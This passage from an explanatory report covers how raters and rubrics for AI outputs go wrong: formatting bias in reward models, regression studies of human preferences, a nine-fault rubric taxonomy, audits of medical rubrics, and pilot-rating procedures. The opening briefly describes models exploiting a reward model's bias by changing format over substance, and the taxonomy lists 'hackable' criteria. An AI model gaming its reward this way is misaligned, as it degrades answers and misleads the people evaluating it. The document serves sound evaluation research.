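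The study's result about training doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers added the biased examples themselves. A reward model developed a significant bias towards a format when biased examples made up less than 1 percent of its training data. In a set of 50,000 comparisons, that would be fewer than 500, which a few raters who like bold text could easily produce.

Later stages of training can then exploit the bias. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a model writes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. If one answer is more accurate and another has more bold text, a biased reward model may score the one with more bold text higher. *From Lists to Emojis* points out that changing the format is usually easier than improving the answer, so a model trained to raise its reward will tend to change the format first.

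### Predicting preferences from nine features

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tried to explain preferences with measures of substance as well as style. They gathered 1.3 million human choices between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. The choices came from Chatbot Arena, an earlier study of long answers, and posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange. On those two sites, a comment counts as preferred over another if it appeared later but has a higher score.

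They then sampled 5,074 pairs of answers and used software and language models to score every answer on nine features. They used a logistic regression to predict which answer people preferred from the differences between the two answers' scores.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.591 |
| Completeness | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | 0.121 |
| Fluency | 0.092 |
| Factuality | 0.052 |
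| Specificity | 0.042 |
| Grammar | −0.038 |
| Relevance | −0.308 |

The regression picked the preferred answer 68 percent of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o did (69 percent). Jahan and colleagues conclude that coherence and completeness influence people most. Coherence here means how logically an answer is organised, so the strongest predictor reflects both substance and presentation.

Taken literally, the weight for relevance would mean that people prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that both answers may be about equally relevant, or that long-winded answers may score well on relevance but put people off. But if relevance hardly differed between answers, the regression would have little basis for giving it so large a weight.

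A likelier explanation is that relevant answers also tend to be coherent and complete. In a simpler linear regression with only two features, coherence might have a correlation of 0.30 with winning, and relevance 0.18. If the two features correlate with each other at 0.8, the standardised weight for relevance is (0.18 − 0.8 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.8²), or −0.17. Relevant answers still win more often, but relevance gets a negative weight because its correlation with winning is below the 0.24 expected from its correlation with coherence alone.

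The small weight for factuality calls for the same caution. Voters may not have checked the facts, as in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues. The automatic fact-checker may have made mistakes, which would weaken the link between its scores and the votes. It's also possible that both answers were usually accurate. The regression can't show which of these explanations apply, so it isn't a reason to give accuracy less weight in a rubric.

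### Liking a format and checking a rule

None of the nine features in *LFQA-HP-1M* covers compliance with a formatting instruction, and the prompts are questions, which seldom contain one. Arena's style features count lists and headers without recording whether the user asked for them. An answer with a list may win because the user requested three bullets, but a list is a fault if the user requested plain text. A single coefficient for lists averages over both cases and over all the prompts that don't mention formatting.

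In GDPval, experts wrote reasons for their choices, and GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. These reasons come closer to explaining a choice because a person names the fault, but they do not measure how often outputs break formatting rules. An expert may reject a document for stray black squares that no instruction had forbidden, or prefer a document that broke a layout rule because of its content. People can also choose quickly and find reasons afterwards.

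Arena's votes could help separate voters' taste in formatting from compliance with instructions. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced a public set of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with the vote, the full text, and counts of tokens and Markdown elements for each. About 21 percent of recent prompts carry the label "instruction following". Researchers could group prompts by whether they request a list, forbid one or don't mention layout, then estimate the effect of lists on votes in each group.

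If voters reward compliance with formatting instructions, responses with lists should win more often when the user requested lists and less often when the user forbade them. The effect of lists on the remaining prompts would be a better estimate of voters' taste, though it would still partly reflect the quality of the responses. Researchers would have to read or relabel the prompts first, because the existing label covers many kinds of instruction and depends on the model that assigns it. Of the prompts that LMArena's earlier classifier labelled as instruction following, only 57 percent were correct when checked against labels from four larger models. Its replacement reached 89 percent but missed more of the prompts that qualified.

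## Audits of rubrics and the faults they find

Careful raters can't repair a faulty rubric, and faults are common in guidelines for human raters. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, cites an analysis of such guidelines from major language-technology conferences and journals, in which 77 percent of the guidelines had at least one of eight weaknesses. These weaknesses include ambiguous definitions, unclear scales and unaddressed edge cases. They also include ethical oversights, so the share of guidelines with faults that affect scoring may be lower.

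### Nine faults, planted on purpose

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) sort rubric faults into nine types, a list they call the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). Experts wrote criticisms of real rubrics, and a language model proposed groups for them. The experts then revised the groups over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics, until they found nothing new in further rubrics.

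| Fault | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | The item relies on words such as "clear" without explaining what counts |
| Ungrounded verification | Raters must check a fact but have no answer, source or procedure |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the prompt required |
| Rigid | The item is stricter or narrower than the prompt |
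| Redundant | Two items score the same behaviour |
| Misaligned | The item scores something other than the task |
| Hackable | Length, keywords or sheer numbers can earn the top score |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Secondary items can make up for failing the main one |

Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic items make scores inconsistent. With the other faults, raters can fully agree on a score that measures the wrong thing.

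Aich and colleagues tested whether each fault leaves recognisable traces. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from *GDPval* and half from a test of command-line work, and damaged them by deleting criteria, duplicating them, merging them in pairs or having a model rewrite them. In the main test, they planted each of eight faults in a separate copy of every rubric, affecting half the criteria, which produced 480 damaged rubrics. (They tested weighting separately.) They then took 17 measurements of each rubric, such as the number of criteria and how similar they were, and trained a simple classifier to name the planted fault. It was right 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. They also had a language model read the task and the rubric and either name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7 percent of the time.

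This comparison favours the classifier, which used the differences between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. The language model saw only one version, as would anyone checking a new draft. Its mistakes are still a reason not to rely on a chatbot to check a rubric. It recognised only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound and identified none of the 60 with planted ungrounded items. Some of its false alarms may have been justified, though, since Aich and colleagues treated the experts' originals as free of faults.

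Automatic measurements miss some faults too. Merging two criteria into one raised the rubric's relevance score, because a merged item covers more of the task. Software that chose rubrics by that score would favour bundled items such as "gives the correct cause in three short bullets".

### Weights and a simulated panel

Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on less essential criteria. A simulated panel judged what was essential. For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five experts, such as a cardiologist and an ambulance service's medical director for a task on emergency heart care, and voted in their place. The abstract, however, attributes the judgments to "an expert panel", and a later passage calls the panel "real".

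Each of the five simulated experts marked every criterion as essential or not. If *n* of them called a criterion essential, its score was (*n* − 2.5) / 2.5, so four votes gave 0.6 and one vote gave −0.6. Aich and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the weights in each rubric. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same score, so the scores gave no ranking to compare with the weights. Across the other 48, the correlation averaged 0.195 and was negative in 10.

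In those 10 rubrics, a human expert and GPT-5.5 disagreed about what mattered. Either may have been wrong, and five characters played by one model do not give five independent opinions. Only six vote totals are possible, so many criteria tie, and the correlation for a short rubric can fall slightly below zero by chance. Real specialists would have to vote to establish whether the weights were backwards. The writers of the hospital rubric could ask several ward managers which items a summary can't do without, before showing them any weights.

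### What model judges flag in medical rubrics

Physicians wrote the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a test based on 525 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models check these criteria against an earlier version of RIFT that had eight labels.

| Fault | Flagged by GPT-5.4 (%) | Flagged by most of the five models (%) |
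|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4 | 55.9 |
| Subjective | 40.7 | 16.4 |
| Non-atomic | 29.6 | 11.3 |
| Ungrounded | 23.3 | 20.6 |
| Missing criteria (share of conversations) | 97.7 | 89.1 |

No person checked these labels, and the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty. Average kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault. Models agreed much better on whether a response met a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. The high rate for "misaligned or rigid" is particularly hard to interpret. A physician may require a drug warning the user never requested, and a model could call that criterion misaligned even though the warning is good medicine.

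In a smaller audit in *C2* (2026), researchers labelled by hand 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B, without knowing which of two systems had produced each one. Of these, 33.8 percent relied only on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?" and 26.3 percent included criteria unrelated to the prompt. Those shares were 5.0 and 12.5 percent in rubrics from a version of the model trained to write better ones. The audit shows that such faults are common in the rubrics of one small model, but it doesn't measure how often physicians make them.

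Dixit and Hosseini have stronger evidence that bundling changes scores. They split each item that listed several requirements into separate items, divided its points equally among them, and had the same model regrade the same responses. Suppose a response contains one of the three facts listed in a 6-point item. If the item requires "at least one of the following", the response earns 6 points before the split and 2 afterwards. If it requires "all of the following", the response earns 0 before and 2 afterwards.

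In conversations with such items, splitting the "at least one" lists lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, and splitting the "all" lists raised them by 18.9. Across the whole test, the two effects partly cancelled out. When two other models graded six models' responses, splitting every list lowered average scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points but didn't change the ranking. On a mental health test, where over half of the "at least one" lists were penalties, splitting raised most scores.

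Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a changed score doesn't prove the original rule wrong. "Mentions at least one safe painkiller" may be exactly what the physician meant. A rule that combines substance and format is harder to defend. If "gives the correct cause in three bullets" is worth 6 points, summaries B and C both earn nothing. If the rule is split in two, they both earn 3. This is fairer to each, but readers who see only the total still can't tell them apart.

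### Rules for writing criteria

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, wrote a set of rules for criteria as part of a prompt for GPT-4.1, whose rubrics they used to train other models. Most of the rules suit human raters equally well:

- The items together cover everything a good response needs, and no error lowers the score twice.
- Each item covers one thing. Most items that contain "and" can become two.
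- Items are specific enough for a yes or no. "The response must be accurate" is too vague.
- Each item contains the answer. "States the cause" becomes "States that two nurses worked from different copies of the medication chart".
- Raters can check the item without searching for information elsewhere.
- "Yes" always means that the response did well.

The last rule would have prevented the confusion in InstructGPT's rating form, where "yes" meant failure on one question and success on another. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a model should fail about half the items. That makes sense in training, because a model can't learn how to improve from an item that every response passes. But it would be a mistake when rating formatting compliance. The prompt asked for three bullets, so the rubric should include that item even if every summary passes.

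In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same rules to human experts, who wrote rubrics for questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The researchers explain that each item has to contain its answer because a rater from elsewhere can't check a point that only a native speaker would know. Neither study measured what each rule contributes. Only one expert graded each Arabic response, so Abdoli and colleagues couldn't calculate agreement between raters.

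A rubric that ignores such rules can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses in 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6 percent of the time without a rubric and 42.9 percent with rubrics it had written from the prompts alone. Shen and colleagues blame criteria that are too general, favour the worse response, or overlap and so count one quality several times. Human raters might ignore a bad criterion that a model would apply literally, but their guidelines usually forbid this.

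### Faults that blur substance and format

Several faults matter especially when a rubric scores substance and format separately. The table shows each one in a rubric for the hospital summary, with a correction.

| Fault | Faulty criterion | Corrected criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Double penalty | The top substance level reads "accurate, complete and in three bullets", and a format item also covers bullets | The top level reads "accurate and complete", and only the format item covers bullets |
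| Content joined to format | "Gives the correct cause in three bullets" | "States that two nurses worked from different copies of the chart" and, separately, "Has exactly three bullets" |
| No anchor | "Is well formatted" | "Has exactly three bullets" |
| Rule not in the prompt | "Starts each bullet with a bold label" | No item, unless the hospital adds the rule to its prompt |
| Dependence on another item | "Every bullet is under 20 words: yes / no" | "Every bullet is under 20 words: yes / no / not applicable, if there are no bullets" |
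| No way to decline | "The stated cause is correct: yes / no" | "The stated cause matches the incident report: yes / no / cannot judge, because …" |
| No tolerance | "Consists of three bullets and nothing else" | "Has exactly three bullets. Ignore one opening or closing line" |
| Counting by eye | "Every bullet looks shorter than 20 words" | "Every bullet is under 20 words by the count shown beside it" |
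| Wrong view | "Has exactly three bullets", judged from the raw text | "Has exactly three bullets", judged from the text as ward staff will see it |

To find redundant items, Aich and colleagues suggest removing one and checking whether the rubric still measures the same things. This test can miss a double penalty caused by a few words in a broader scale. For example, removing the substance scale would lose information, so the scale would pass, even though its top level repeats the rule about bullets. Writers can catch the overlap by scoring responses with exactly one fault. Summary B should lose marks only for format, and C only for substance. If B's substance score also drops, the two scales overlap.

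If the criterion is "is well formatted", one rater may count bullets while another objects to a cramped paragraph, so the scores mix compliance with presentation. If the hospital also cares how easy a summary is to read, it needs a separate presentation scale with its own anchors. The top level could be "a ward manager would find the cause on a first reading".

The rubric writer has to read the whole conversation before removing an item on the grounds that the user never stated the rule. Under RIFT, a strict item is legitimate if the user gave the instruction in an earlier message. Raters also need to see the earlier messages, or they will approve a response that ignores the instruction.

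Summary B has no bullets. Without a "not applicable" option, a careful rater could answer the question about bullet length "yes" because no bullet is too long, or "no" because there are no short bullets. With the option, the pass rate for length covers only the summaries that have bullets. If a model writes bullets in only 10 of 100 summaries and keeps them all short, its pass rate is 100 percent, based on 10 summaries. Readers need to see the number of summaries next to the rate.

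"Cannot judge" means that the question applies but the rater lacks the evidence to answer it. For *OCTAVE*, a test of AI agents that build browser games, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people play 67 of the games and check them against written requirements. The players marked 66 of 307 requirements (21.5 percent) as indeterminate. The share was 17.0 percent for requirements that the agent had been given and 28.0 percent for hidden ones, which cover deeper behaviour such as unusual game states. The players judged 75.9 percent of the other 241 requirements satisfied. If the form had forced a yes or no on all 307, the share judged satisfied could have been anywhere from 59.6 to 81.1 percent, depending on how the players guessed on the 66 indeterminate ones. Each game had only one player, so it is unknown whether a second would have been unsure about the same requirements.

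A tolerance should apply only to what the prompt leaves open. Under the hospital rubric, raters can ignore an opening line because the prompt doesn't mention one, but a 20-word bullet still breaks the limit of "under 20 words". The guideline also has to specify how to count "double-checked" or "10 mg". Xia and colleagues' test of document formats shows how easily a judge overlooks small failures, and a program that displays the word count removes that risk. For summary A, it would show 12, 11 and 12 words.

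Aich and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires "exactly 20 pages", which nobody can check without a stated font and page size. Bullets cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because a list that looks tidy in a chat window may appear as hyphens and asterisks in the rating tool. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), two people reviewed the rubric for each of 180 tasks and judged, among other things, whether the criteria relied on evidence that the grader could see.

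*OCTAVE* suggests that what raters see can make a large difference. A judge model that read only each game's code marked 46.9 percent of the 241 requirements as met, while people who played the games marked 75.9 percent. The gap may also reflect other differences between the model and human judges, and the model failed every requirement of any game it predicted wouldn't run. For JSON, by contrast, the rater or a validator has to check the raw text, because a program will read it. Raters of substance may do better with plain text, as the section on halo effects explained, which would require two views of the same response.

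### Criteria that change once people see outputs

Guideline writers often discover what they want only when they read real responses. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied this with five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had received advice from a dietitian or help from a tutor. Each participant read three prompts from one field and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three models' answers to each prompt and could revise or add criteria. The table gives the average number of criteria per person about visual formatting.

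| Participants | Before seeing answers | Written or revised after |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 0 | 1.4 |
| Maths teachers | 0 | 1.8 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Lay users, maths | 1.0 | 1.6 |

None of the experts mentioned visual formatting until they saw how the models had laid out their answers. One dietitian then added that a response "should include a bulleted list of foods beneath recommendations". The dietitians also gave an average of 4.2 criteria about how understandable an answer was, up from none.

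These changes could mean that the answers reminded experts of something they had always cared about, or that the experts were copying whatever the three answers happened to do. Szymanski and colleagues compare the second possibility to overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data, but their study can't separate the two explanations. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and return later, if there is money for it, to look for errors and omissions. They didn't test whether this produces better ratings.

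Writing criteria without seeing any responses can also reduce accuracy. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy was 42.9 percent with rubrics written from the prompts alone and 66.8 percent when the rubric writer had also seen sample responses. A model wrote those rubrics, and an experienced dietitian knows far more than a prompt contains, but even an expert may not foresee every way a response can go wrong.

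For formatting compliance, testers can use the prompt to decide which new criteria to keep. Suppose someone testing the hospital rubric sees a summary with "Event", "Cause" and "Outcome" in bold and wants every summary to have those labels. The prompt doesn't require them, so the idea belongs on a presentation scale or in a revised prompt. If it were a format item, summary A would fail for breaking a rule the model never received. Suppose the tester instead finds a summary with three bullets and two indented points under one of them. The prompt does have a rule that applies here, and the guideline needs to explain how to apply it.

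In the study by Abdoli and colleagues, experts tried each question once on a model to check that it was hard enough, and discarded that answer. They then fixed the criteria for a correct answer before running any of the models under test, and afterwards added penalties for the errors they found in each response. Adding penalties afterwards catches errors that nobody predicted, but it gives every response its own list of penalties. A thorough rater will find more errors than a hurried one, and the resulting difference in scores will look like a difference between models.

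### A pilot before the full rating

A pilot uses a small batch of responses to find ambiguous criteria while the rubric is still easy to change. The procedure has five steps, illustrated here with invented figures for the hospital summaries.

1. **Rate a sample twice.** Two people independently score 60 summaries. The researchers for *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 samples for this purpose. The batch should include near misses, such as a 20-word bullet or a list with indented points, because typical summaries may contain few of them.
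2. **Calculate agreement for each item.** The raters disagree about the number of bullets in 7 summaries, about bullet length in 2 and about substance in 15. One figure for the whole rubric would hide these differences. For items that nearly every summary passes, it helps to list how many each rater failed and how many of those were the same.
3. **Read every disagreement.** Of the 7 disagreements about bullets, 5 involve indented points and 2 are slips. Six of the substance disagreements involve summaries that say the patient recovered, where the incident report says only that the patient was stable. One rater treated this as a lesser detail and the other as a false statement that the ward might act on.
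4. **Revise what caused them.** The bullet item now says that indented points count. The substance scale gains the "recovered" case as an example, with the level it should receive. The slips need a word with the rater or a program that counts, and changing the criterion would do nothing for them.
5. **Rate fresh responses.** The same two people score 60 new summaries with the revised rubric. Using the old ones again would partly test whether they remember the discussion.

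When labels disagree, the reference answer may be wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists this among the usual causes of disagreement between model and human labels, along with answers outside the permitted range and overlooked exceptions. A rater may have noticed something in the incident report that the guideline writer missed.

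Rewording a rubric will not remove every disagreement. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, five people labeled each sample after the pilot, and all five chose different labels only about 1 percent of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the guideline was clear and the remaining disagreements were real differences of opinion. The test is weak, however, because five people picking among five labels at random would all differ only 4 percent of the time. Reading the samples on which people still disagreed is a better way to check whether the guideline was clear.

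A fall from 7 disagreements to 2 on the bullet item would be encouraging but could be due to chance. The hospital would need about 150 summaries in each round to have an 80 percent chance of confirming an improvement of that size. The new batch also has to contain about as many indented points as the old one, or the item may appear to have improved only because the hard cases are missing.

Better agreement between raters doesn't guarantee better scores. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the rubric clauses that judge models disagreed about most. On a set of summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose by 0.069, but their scores came no closer to those of human raters. On two other datasets, neither the judges' agreement with each other nor their agreement with human raters improved enough to meet the targets set in advance. Only models used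 the rewritten rubrics, so the result may not carry over to people, but people can also share a misreading. Someone who knows the incident well should therefore check a few scores on which both raters agreed, along with summaries B and C, whose faults are already known.

Aich and colleagues stopped revising their list of faults when new rubrics no longer produced new types. A pilot can likewise stop once new summaries produce no new kinds of disagreement. The writers then keep the wording unchanged for the full rating. If a later response exposes a gap serious enough to change a criterion, raters have to rescore the earlier responses on that criterion, because the old and new scores would otherwise be based on different versions of it.
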